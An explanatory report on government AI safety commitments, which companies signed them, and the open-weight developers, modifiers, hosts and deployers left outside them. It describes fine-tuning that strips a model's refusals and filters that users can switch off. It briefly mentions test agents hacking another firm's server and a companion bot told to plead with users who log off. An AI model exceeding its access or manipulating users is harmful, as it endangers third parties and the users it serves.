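# AI developers, open-source communities and deployers outside government safety commitments

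## The chain of actors between an AI model and its users

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document about safety controls for the most capable AI models. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. No other companies had joined by December 3, when officials met the six to set dates for the first controls, though CNA (2026) lists SpaceX in place of xAI. Many people use AI that doesn't come from these companies. Some use a model from a developer that no government has negotiated with. Others use an app whose maker modified someone else's model, or run a downloaded model on their own laptop.

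A government that wants safety promises from AI companies without passing a law must negotiate for them, and any company may refuse. A signatory is an organisation that formally accepts the resulting text. An absent actor is an organisation or community that affects how AI reaches people and has not accepted the text. How much an absence matters depends on what the actor can do to a model before it reaches users, and on how many users there are.

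In the full chain, a model passes from its developer to a modifier, a hosting site, an inference service or local software, a deployer, an app store or device, and finally the user. Few products go through every step, and one company often handles several. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes OpenAI as a research lab, a model provider and a chatbot deployer at once. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that OpenAI also runs a store for other people's chatbots.

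### Closed models and open-weight models

A language model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights or parameters. The developer sets these numbers through training, which involves running huge amounts of text through the model and adjusting the weights to improve its predictions of the next piece of text. The weights encode the model's abilities and any learned tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who has the file and adequate hardware can run the model.

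The developer of a closed model keeps the model file. Users send text through an interface (usually an API) to computers the developer controls, and receive the answer the same way. The developer can therefore log and screen requests, cut off an abusive customer, or quickly replace the model for everyone. But Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that customers who pay to customise a hosted model can override its safeguards, and that closed providers can see little of what their customers do with the output.

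The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights. People often call such models "open source", but most releases leave out the training data and training code, so "open-weight" is more exact.

A developer cannot recall published weights, because each download is an ordinary copy that runs without any connection to the developer and that its owner can copy again. Deleting the original from a website leaves every existing copy working. A closed provider can push a fix to all its users, while a fix to an open-weight model reaches only the people who choose to install it. Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, together with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open weights and so has some interest in the conclusion that responsibility moves to others after release. That interest hardly affects the technical point about copies, and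 Williams and colleagues, at a research institute with no models to sell, also say that developers are less likely to have oversight of what others do to an open model.

### A hypothetical model, link by link

In a hypothetical case, a start-up of forty people releases Linnet, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters. Others modify the model, a service runs it, and it ends up inside a companion app with two million users.

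The start-up receives text and computing power and decides everything that goes into the weights. It has to put its safeguards in before release. Tse and colleagues interpret the research as showing that leaving hazardous material out of the training text is among the most durable options, because nobody downstream can reactivate a capability the model never learned, though they can still give it the missing information through a search tool. Refusal training is much weaker, because a small number of harmful examples can undo it. The start-up can also release the model in stages, as Z.AI says it did in 2026 with GLM-5.3, which security partners examined before the weights were released. Linnet's makers skip that step, and they have made no commitments to any government or been asked for any.

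A hobbyist then downloads Linnet and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a much smaller dataset. Williams and colleagues, citing earlier work on such enhancements, put the typical cost at under 1% of that of the original training. The hobbyist's dataset contains romantic role-play and a few dozen examples of compliance with requests that Linnet would have refused. The result is a derivative model, Linnet-Uncaged. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards unintentionally. Tse and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data eroded a model's safeguards, and others in which methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Modifiers can also strengthen a model's defences, and Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of concrete harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce"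 as of early 2025, perhaps because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm.

A second volunteer compresses Linnet-Uncaged by storing each number less precisely, a technique called quantization. The model's 30 billion parameters take up 60 gigabytes at 16 bits each but only 15 at 4 bits, which fits on a good gaming computer. The answers get slightly worse, but far more people can run the model at home. Other modifiers merge two or more models by combining their weights. Volunteers and companies modify models on a large scale. A revised version of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) cites an August 2026 count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Neither of Linnet's modifiers has promised a government anything, and probably no government knows to ask them.

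Both volunteers upload their files to a model-hosting site, such as Hugging Face or ModelScope, where others can download them. The site receives the weights and a description page, and normally changes neither. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes such sites as storing models, helping people discover them and connecting them to cloud services. Discovery probably matters most for Linnet-Uncaged, because few people will use a derivative they can't find. A site can require an identity check before a download, attach a warning or remove a model, but none of these measures affects copies already downloaded. A site's neglect can also cause a safeguard to be lost, since use restrictions on an original model do not reliably survive when somebody re-uploads a derivative, according to research cited by Tse and colleagues. If Linnet's licence forbids products for children,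 for example, the page for Linnet-Uncaged may not mention that restriction. The site in this story has terms of service but no commitment to any government.

After the hosting site, the file can go to an inference service, which loads the weights onto its own computers and sells the output. The service has nearly the same controls as a closed provider. It can keep logs, ban customers, and use a second model to screen questions and answers. Alibaba sells this kind of access to models whose weights it also gives away. A user can also install local software that does the same computation at home. That software may come with a filter, but anyone who has the weights can switch it off, and the conversation can stay on the machine. Whether anybody monitors Linnet-Uncaged therefore depends largely on where users find it cheaper or more convenient to run. A mid-sized inference service that has signed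 no safety commitments might offer it unfiltered. Nvidia, which has signed one, may well have made the service's chips, but its commitment concerns frontier models, and selling a chip places no duty on the buyer.

The next actor is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system or offers it in its own product, whether or not it made the model. The companion company rents access to Linnet-Uncaged and adds a character, a memory of past chats, a price, and standing instructions that the user never sees. It has more direct control than any other actor in the chain over what the two million people experience. It can add age checks, limits on use, and a message with a helpline number when somebody mentions suicide. It can also instruct the character to plead with users who try to log off.

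The deployer also knows little about the model and has no record of what the hobbyist removed. The start-up could not have predicted this use. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that no single actor in an AI supply chain has a complete picture of the system, and that one chain can contain several deployers. The European Union's AI Act addresses this by dividing duties among the provider of the model, the provider of the system and the deployer. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that such a division can go wrong, as when software providers in some settings pushed risk management onto end-users who lacked practical control. In the Linnet case, no one has agreed a division of duties with any government, and the companion company has made no promise of its own.

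An app store receives the finished app, with a description and an age rating. It cannot change the model and may not know which one the app uses. It can refuse the app, raise the age rating or remove it, but the deployer can then send customers to a website instead. A device maker can go further and build a model into the phone. If the store is Google's, the chain includes a signatory to the accord with the White House. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes the accord as covering a company's controls over its own models, which do not include its listing of another company's app.

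Users of the companion app are at the end of the chain. They can switch to another app or reword a request, which is sometimes enough to get around a safeguard. They know better than anyone what they use the companion for, but they usually know nothing about what happened to the model before it reached them. Laws may well bind several of the companies behind their conversations, but no voluntary commitment to a government covers those conversations.

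### Four kinds of absence

Reports that a company is "not part of" an agreement can describe four quite different situations.

Linnet's developer was not invited, so its absence is evidence of how officials drew up their list, not of whether it was willing to sign. A company that declined an invitation has shown some objection to the terms or the process. Outsiders can establish that a company declined only from a published invitation or a refusal on the record, and governments have less reason to announce who refused than who signed.

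Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch in September 2026, but neither company signed the accord, as Stan (2026) reports in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* also lists the head of the chipmaker AMD and two Palantir executives among the guests who did not sign. Attendance alone does not show whether Microsoft disliked the text, wanted more time or was never asked to sign. These companies may still join, since Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, the accord's reported drafter, called it something "that the whole industry could come to". Not signing this accord also does not mean a company has stayed out of every agreement, since Microsoft and Amazon had both signed an earlier set of White House commitments in 2023.

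Those 2023 commitments also illustrate the remaining situation, in which a company signs but the text does not cover the relevant product. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*, they applied only to future "frontier models" superior to the systems then available. They therefore covered none of the products that the seven signatories already had on the market. The 2026 accord has a different gap. The risks it names are cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that break into technical systems. A signatory's companion app might make lonely teenagers dependent on it without posing any of these risks. The accord also contains a broader line about technology behaving as intended, which might cover such a case, although the company could reply that the app had behaved as intended.

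Confusing these situations leads to the wrong remedy. Inviting more organizations to sign could bring in Linnet's developer, but it would not help with a product that a signatory already sells and the text does not cover.

### Counting the users

Reach is the number of people or businesses that use a model or product. Nobody measures it directly for most of the chain, and proxies can give very different figures for the same product.

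The companion company has two million registered accounts, but some people have two and many stopped using the app after a weekend. Suppose that 300,000 people open it in a given month. The inference service has one customer in its records. The hosting site may have recorded only one download, when the service copied the file. It counted that download under Linnet-Uncaged, so the app's use does not appear on Linnet's own page.

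Download counts can overstate or understate a model's use. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open language models, lists automated software pipelines, bots and repeated requests as sources of inflation, particularly for small models. It also says downloads can be undercounted because a large deployment may need only one download, cloud companies keep their own stored copies, and some traffic goes through other sites such as ModelScope. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used internal Hugging Face records with duplicates removed, which are more precise than the public totals. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) relied on public totals recorded daily from September 2024, because Hugging Face's public interface gave running totals without a history.

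The "likes" that users give to models are no substitute for download counts. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found a rank correlation of only 0.36 between the two, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order. *The ATOM Report* finds that downloads closely track the other available usage data, so they seem adequate for comparing model families, but they cannot show how many people use a model.

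Inference services count tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes, because they charge by them. A few heavy users can use as many tokens as a large number of light users. If each of the 300,000 active companion users uses 4,000 tokens a day on 20 days of the month, the app uses 24 billion tokens that month. A software firm running 100 coding agents, each using 10 million tokens a day, would use the same amount in 24 days, so a ranking by token count would place the two customers level.

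The number of monthly active users comes closest to a count of people. Usually only the deployer has that number, and the deployer has a commercial reason to advertise the two million figure instead.

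## How governments chose whom to negotiate with, and who signed

A ministry or a White House office usually draws up the list of companies to approach. Officials and the companies then agree a text, and the companies that accept it announce their commitment, often with a president or prime minister present. Some texts stay open to later signatories. Governments disclose very little about how they choose companies, so outsiders mostly have to infer the criteria from the names made public. Those names suggest that officials have considered how capable a company's models are, where it has its headquarters, whether it keeps its model weights closed, and how easily its chief executive can get a meeting. The mix has changed a good deal since 2023.

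### The White House commitments of 2023

In May 2023 the Biden administration called the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to a meeting. Its fact sheet, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI policy documents as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), described them as heads of American companies "at the forefront of AI innovation". By July 21, when President Biden announced the first commitments, Amazon, Inflection and Meta had joined the original four. All seven companies were American. Officials had by then consulted twenty other governments, including those of Japan, the UK, Kenya and Chile, but no foreign company had yet had a chance to sign.

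The companies made eight promises. They would test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and share information about risks with one another and governments. They would guard unreleased model weights, make it easier for outsiders to report flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, and publish what their systems could and could not do. They also promised to prioritise research on societal risks and to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

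The limit to future frontier models comes from a scope clause in the full text, which Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) reproduces. Under the clause, promises that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2. A few promises mention no models, so the limit does not apply to them. One of these commits the companies "generally" to protecting children, among other things, which would in principle cover children using products already on sale, but the wording is so broad that it is hard to tell what would break the promise. The companies intended all the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

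Eight more companies signed on September 12, 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Frontier capability cannot have been the only test, because Salesforce sells customer-management software, Palantir sells data analysis, and Scale AI was best known for preparing other companies' training data. Stability AI published open weights for its image generators. Cohere, which is Canadian, and Stability AI, which is British, were the first signatories from outside the United States.

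The September round therefore included companies further along the chain from developer to user than the July round had, but the commitments changed little to suit them. They mostly cover a company's own systems and weights, so a deployer that uses another company's model has no unreleased weights to protect.

In July 2024, Apple became the sixteenth company to sign, according to Reuters' *Apple signs on to voluntary US scheme to manage AI risks*. So the list had stayed open for a year, and the White House announced each addition.

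### The Seoul commitments

The UK and South Korea included a wider group of companies at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists nine American companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai (now Z.AI) from China.

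The British announcement called the signatories "the most significant AI technology companies around the world". That was an overstatement, since Alibaba was missing and two of the companies came from the country hosting the summit. Nationality probably counted alongside capability. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, praised how many parts of the world the list covered, and getting a Chinese company to sign was a diplomatic success in itself.

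Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below them. Signatories also promised not to develop or deploy any model they could not keep below the thresholds. The companies set these thresholds themselves, with input from "trusted actors".

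AGORA's full text of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) applies only to frontier AI, which it defines as general-purpose AI that can "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". That threshold rises whenever somebody releases a better model, so a company can sign and still have no obligations for a model that is a year behind the leaders. The threshold in the 2023 White House text is ambiguous, because it refers to the "current" frontier and then names models from that year. If it stayed at the July 2023 level, many ordinary models have since passed it. The hypothetical Linnet might well beat GPT-4 overall if its makers released it in 2026. Had they signed both texts, they could have to test it for safety under the White House text but have no obligations for it under the Seoul text.

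The Seoul text also defines a role for a company's "home government", the government of the country where it has its headquarters. The home government is among the trusted actors that should have a say in the thresholds, and among those with whom the company should share details too sensitive to publish. Zhipu.ai's home government is in Beijing, so signing the British and South Korean document did not oblige it to show either government anything confidential. A loose community of volunteers who modify models has no headquarters, and the text makes no provision for it.

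When the White House and Seoul commitments were made, open release did not count against a company. Neither text discouraged companies from publishing weights. Both required companies to protect unreleased weights, and the White House asked them to consider security risks before releasing any. Meta and the Technology Innovation Institute used their statements at Seoul to promote their open models.

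Four more companies joined on February 7, 2025, just before the Paris summit: Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai. According to MLex (2025), the additions appeared in an update to a British government document, and the UK technology ministry did not respond to requests for comment. It is therefore unclear whether the companies applied or officials approached them.

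The two Chinese additions, 01.ai and MiniMax, make kinds of product that most commitments miss. MLex describes 01.ai as a specialist in open-source language models and MiniMax as a developer of character-based chatbots, among other things. But the Seoul commitments apply only to frontier models, so they would not cover a MiniMax companion character running on an older model. DeepSeek did not join, although its new app had just sent Nvidia's share price down sharply. In June 2026, the page for the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) was still dated February 7, 2025, which suggests that no company had joined the twenty signatories since then.

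### The European Union's code of practice

Any provider of a general-purpose AI model may sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice without an invitation. Independent experts prepared the code, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on July 10, 2025. To sign, a provider emails a completed form to the EU's AI Office, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

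The code also rests on a law, unlike the American and Seoul texts. The AI Act places obligations on providers of general-purpose models whether they sign or not, and the code is one accepted way to show compliance. Signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty. They also have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the code consistently. Providers that don't sign must show compliance another way, and the law firm UGGC Avocats reports in *AI Act* (2025) that the Commission had announced stricter controls for them.

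A company that stays out therefore faces consequences, and it cannot say that nobody asked it to sign. On July 18, 2025, eight days after the code's publication, Meta's director of international affairs announced that the company would not adopt it. The European Commission lists Meta among the signatories of a later code on AI-generated content, so the company did not object to every European code.

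xAI signed in part. The code has three chapters, of which two, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, matters only to the few companies whose models the AI Act treats as posing "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. xAI accepted the third chapter and left the other two, so it has to satisfy the law on transparency and copyright by its own means.

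The European Commission's list of full signatories shrank from 28 organisations in April 2026 to 21 in September, not counting xAI. Eight little-known organisations, including Accexible, Lawise and Humane Technology, were no longer listed, and one, AI Studio Delta, had been added. The Commission gave no reason on the page. Some of the eight may have turned out not to provide a general-purpose model, in which case they had nothing to sign for. The same large companies were on both lists: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

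Neither list includes Apple, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. Zhipu.ai and MiniMax are also missing, although both had signed at Seoul. A Chinese company might have several reasons to sign a statement at a summit but not a code that a regulator will use to check on it, and none of these companies has to explain its decision.

### The unpublished framework of August 2026

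At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, governments put less weight on safety than they had at the first summit in Bletchley in 2023. The New Delhi Declaration was an agreement among governments and places no duty on any company. According to the government-technology news site MeriTalk, it stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", among other things, and this framing suited the Trump administration.

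American officials could already test some models before release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation inherited testing agreements that its predecessor had made with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Each agreement was between the government and one developer, so a third company had no common text to sign.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a broader arrangement for reviewing frontier models. The director of the National Security Agency would decide what counted as a "covered frontier model", and the tests for this could be classified, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. A company outside the process might therefore be unable to find out how close its own model was to being covered.

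Officials presented the result at the White House on August 4 to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and others. The companies agreed to it, and the administration decided not to publish it. Outsiders know about it from press reports and people who spoke to journalists. One of those people told Nolan that only a handful of companies had been in the room for the briefing.

On these accounts, the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. Nolan's source said that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". A developer may hand over such a model for up to 30 days before release, in a form as close as possible to the one it plans to launch. Various administration officials review the model, with no single agency in charge. During that time, the model sits in a high-security environment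 with detailed access logs, and even the developer's own staff may have limited use of it. Some "trusted partners" get early access to the most powerful models, but the administration has not published their names.

Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. Nolan reports two opposite views of how this affects the companies that make them. Being outside it might help them catch up, because they have one less hurdle before a launch, or it might hurt them, because customers may prefer a closed model that appears to have government approval. Companies that work with open weights told her they were unsure whether they could submit a model even if they wanted to.

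The exclusion is odd from a safety point of view. Nobody can recall published weights, so a review before release should be more useful for an open-weight model than for a closed one. The most likely explanation is that the open-weight models that most worry US officials come from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which were never likely to join a voluntary American review. That does not explain why American open-weight developers have no way to take part, and the reports give no official reason.

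The secrecy also means that companies that were not at the briefing cannot follow the framework voluntarily, because they have not seen the text. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington policy group, made a similar complaint on the public's behalf. Smaller developers told Nolan they feared that a few dominant firms were shaping the rules.

### The accord of September 29

Eight weeks later the White House produced a text that everybody could read. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. The signatories agreed to four "layers of controls and audits":

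1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after deployment. These cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they should ensure that models do not hack into systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that somebody fixes any problem.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the same controls.
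4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

If a company's AI agent breaks into another firm's server during a test, as agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had done earlier in the year, and the monitoring software misses it, the internal team should notice the gap. If the team doesn't, the auditor should. Whichever of them notices should tell the board committee. The companies also agreed to meet to develop common standards, and the text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

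This design assumes that the developer is a large corporation. A start-up of forty people may have no independent directors to put on a committee and little money for an external auditor. The hobbyist who made Linnet-Uncaged has no board. The accord's opening refers to every company that trains and deploys frontier models, but only six signed, and the accord cannot bind the rest.

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. All six companies are American. Capability explains most of the names but not all of the selection, since Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker, while Microsoft, which develops models and had taken part in the August meeting, did not sign. Publishing open weights cannot have disqualified a company, because Meta and Nvidia have both done so. The six signed as the White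 House lunch ended, and one of them had reportedly drafted the text. Political access therefore probably mattered more than in any earlier process, and a company whose chief executive is not invited to such a lunch has no obvious way to take part.

On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the director of the Office of Personnel Management and an undersecretary of defense. Trump linked it to the accord, but El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing in the announcements that gave it a role in enforcing the pledge. Its job includes the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and critical infrastructure operators. That could eventually give some groups absent from the accord a channel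 to the White House, though Trump set no timeline and did not specify the group's powers.

Another text appeared in Europe before the American companies had put theirs into practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, November 10, 2026). CeSIA, a French safety group, said the call lacked enforcement power. Microsoft signed only six weeks after the White House lunch, so a general dislike of safety pledges probably doesn't explain why it did not sign the accord. Mistral's signature fits what happened at Seoul, where the host country's own companies signed.

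CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the deadlines from the American task force's December 3 meeting with the accord's signatories. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

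The deadline for the board committee is less firm. Each company "will aim to" have the committee meet by January 31, 2027 to review its compliance with the accord. Outsiders will be able to check for themselves whether a company announces a process by the end of December, but it will be harder for them to tell whether the auditor sees enough to be useful. The White House has announced no penalty for a missed date.

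### Who appears on which list

The table covers the four processes with a published list of signatories. "Not found" means the organisation's name is not on the list. It does not imply that the organisation received an invitation or refused to sign. The EU column uses the September 2026 list.

| Organisation | White House, 2023–24 | Seoul, 2024–25 | EU code of practice | White House accord, 2026 |
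|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Meta | Signed | Signed | Declined | Signed |
| Nvidia | Signed | Signed (2025) | Not found | Signed |
| xAI | Not found | Signed | Signed in part | Signed |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Signed | Not found (chief executive attended) |
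| Amazon | Signed | Signed | Signed | Not found (founder attended) |
| Apple | Signed (2024) | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Mistral | Not found | Signed | Signed | Not found |
| Z.AI (Zhipu.ai) | Not found | Signed | Not found | Not found |
| MiniMax | Not found | Signed (2025) | Not found | Not found |
| Alibaba | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| DeepSeek | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
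| Moonshot | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Stability AI | Signed | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Salesforce | Signed | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Hugging Face | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Character.AI | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all four. Stability AI and Salesforce, which the Biden White House recruited in its second round, are on none of the later lists. The White House had sixteen signatories under Biden and six under his successor. Most of the companies included for something other than building frontier models are no longer among them.

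Meta's refusal is the only one in the table with a source, but that doesn't show that the other companies were willing. The EU code is open to every provider, so Apple has at least chosen not to sign it so far, though it may never have publicly explained why.

The same reasoning applies to Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot if they provide their models in the EU. For the other three processes, there is no record of an invitation to any of them or of a refusal. Chinese nationality did not keep companies out at Seoul, where three Chinese developers eventually signed. It probably did in Washington, because officials there regard Chinese open-weight releases as part of the problem. Chinese companies have also made safety commitments in China.

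Hugging Face, the hosting site, and Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, also signed none of the four texts, but an invitation might not have changed much for them. The texts mostly cover what a company does with models it develops itself. Hugging Face could sign the EU code for a general-purpose model of its own, but its signature would not cover the files that other people upload. None of the texts has a suitable clause for Hugging Face to promise identity checks before risky downloads, or for Character.AI to promise limits on how long a teenager can chat. The closest is the line about protecting children that seven companies accepted in July 2023.

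## Open-weight developers with many users and no seat

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot signed none of the commitments in the table above, yet they publish the weights of some of the most widely used open models in the world. Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, also releases open-weight models and is on neither the White House nor the Seoul list. Three other Chinese developers, Z.AI (then called Zhipu), MiniMax and 01.ai, signed the Seoul commitments.

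Participation is just as mixed outside China. Mistral has signed the Seoul commitments, the EU code and the Paris Call. Reflection AI, an American start-up, and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, are on neither the White House lists nor the Seoul list.

### Downloads and tokens

*Economies of Open Intelligence*, the most careful download count, covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. It counts at most one download per user per day and leaves out models with fewer than 200 downloads. Its main rankings also leave out models more than a year old, because automated software keeps downloading old models that few people use.

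On this measure, Chinese organisations received 17.1% of downloads in the year to August 2025 and American ones 15.8%, the first time China had led. DeepSeek had 9.6% and Alibaba's Qwen 4.6%. French organisations, including Mistral, had 1.0% in total.

Models published by individuals and online communities accounted for more than half of the downloads. Many of these are derivatives of company models such as Qwen, so a company's own share of downloads understates how widely its work is used.

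The count is also weak evidence about powerful models. The median model people downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, and the hypothetical Linnet is more than seventy times that size. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, which would take about 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. Hardly anyone can run that at home, so most of its users must use it through Moonshot or an inference service.

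In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to more than 300 models. They concentrated on the 13 months to November 2025. By the end of that period, open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens. Chinese open-weight models averaged 13% over the year, and their weekly share ranged from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks.

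The table shows the ten open-weight developers whose models handled the most tokens. The figures for OpenAI and Google cover only their open-weight models.

| Developer | Tokens on OpenRouter, Nov 2024–Nov 2025 (trillions) | Signed the Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 14.37 | No |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 5.59 | No |
| Meta | 3.96 | Yes |
| Mistral | 2.92 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 1.65 | Yes |
| MiniMax | 1.26 | Yes (2025) |
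| Z.AI | 1.18 | Yes |
| TNG | 1.13 | No |
| Moonshot | 0.92 | No |
| Google | 0.82 | Yes |

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot account for 62% of the tokens in this table, and the six Seoul signatories for 35%. Models from developers that had not signed the Seoul commitments therefore accounted for most open-weight use on this one service.

Researchers dispute how far that result generalises. Aubakirova and colleagues call OpenRouter a representative lens on how people use language models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* rejects OpenRouter's data as a measure of open-model use because the platform covers a limited set of users and models and favours models without an API elsewhere. This objection matters most for the split between open and closed models.

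A firm that uses only Claude has little reason to go through OpenRouter, so OpenRouter's figures probably overstate open models' share of usage. According to research cited in the same paper, closed models account for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue.

OpenRouter's data also excludes models that people run on their own machines. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, questions the finding that small models are losing ground, since developers design models under 15 billion parameters to run efficiently. Both studies also have commercial ties. Hugging Face staff helped write the download study, and OpenRouter wrote the token study with the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz.

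Figures for 2026 are less reliable. The news site The State of AI wrote in July 2026 that "by some counts" Chinese open models handled close to half of the enterprise tokens on platforms like OpenRouter. *25 Tech Giants Defend Open-Weight AI. The Two Biggest Didn’t Show* (Park, 2026) puts the Chinese share of OpenRouter tokens above 50% by June, but the article appears to be machine-written. Neither article includes a calculation. The share plausibly kept rising after 2025, given that year's trend, but its current level is unconfirmed.

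Download and OpenRouter token counts exclude people who use a developer's own app, such as the free DeepSeek chatbot. Such apps are probably the most common way for people without a technical background to use a Chinese open-weight model.

### How far behind the frontier

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed closed ones by about four months. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, put two Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

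A lag measured in months is easy to misread. It depends on which tests the evaluators choose, and a developer can tune a model to do well on public tests. It also compares only released models, and closed developers may have stronger ones in-house. The British estimate covers two models and one kind of risk, so it can't support claims about biological risk or about Chinese models in general. When progress is fast, four months can separate two very different levels of ability.

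Still, Dario Amodei, a rival with no reason to overstate the progress of Chinese developers, gives a similar figure. In a statement Anthropic published on July 27, 2026, he wrote that distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier. Distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch.

A lag of this size also matters for the Seoul commitments, which cover only frontier models. Even if DeepSeek had signed them, it might have had almost no obligations, despite its large reach.

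### What the developer still controls

A developer that publishes weights can attach a licence to them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that, among the most popular models, 55% of downloads in 2025 were of models with an open-use licence, 31% were of models with no documented licence, and under 10% were of models with an acceptable-use policy. So most developers of popular models have not reserved even a legal right to object to a harmful use. Some, including Meta with its Llama models, make users accept conditions before downloading. These conditions may deter a company with lawyers, but they won't deter somebody already planning a crime.

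Developers can also build safeguards into the weights by leaving hazardous material out of the training data, but outsiders usually can't check whether they have. Models with disclosed and available training data made up 79% of downloads up to 2022 but about 39% in 2025. Ai2 is unusual because its Olmo models are fully open, according to The ATOM Project, which campaigns for American open models.

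A developer can also offer a model through its own service before publishing the weights. Moonshot appears to have done this with Kimi K3, which debuted in mid-July 2026 with the weights due on July 27, according to Park. Such a gap gives testers some time to find problems while the developer can still withhold the weights. It is unclear whether Moonshot used the gap for safety testing.

After releasing a model, an open-weight developer keeps full control only of the version it hosts, such as DeepSeek's own chatbot. A safety commitment could therefore meaningfully constrain both the developer's decision to release a model and its hosted service.

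### Why they did not sign

At least some Chinese companies had the chance to join at Seoul. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that the creators of the commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, after realising how much the commitments would lose without the second-largest AI power. Only Zhipu signed. Singer does not name the other companies or give their answers, so it remains unknown whether Alibaba or DeepSeek was among them. He says the low turnout did not necessarily reflect a lack of interest.

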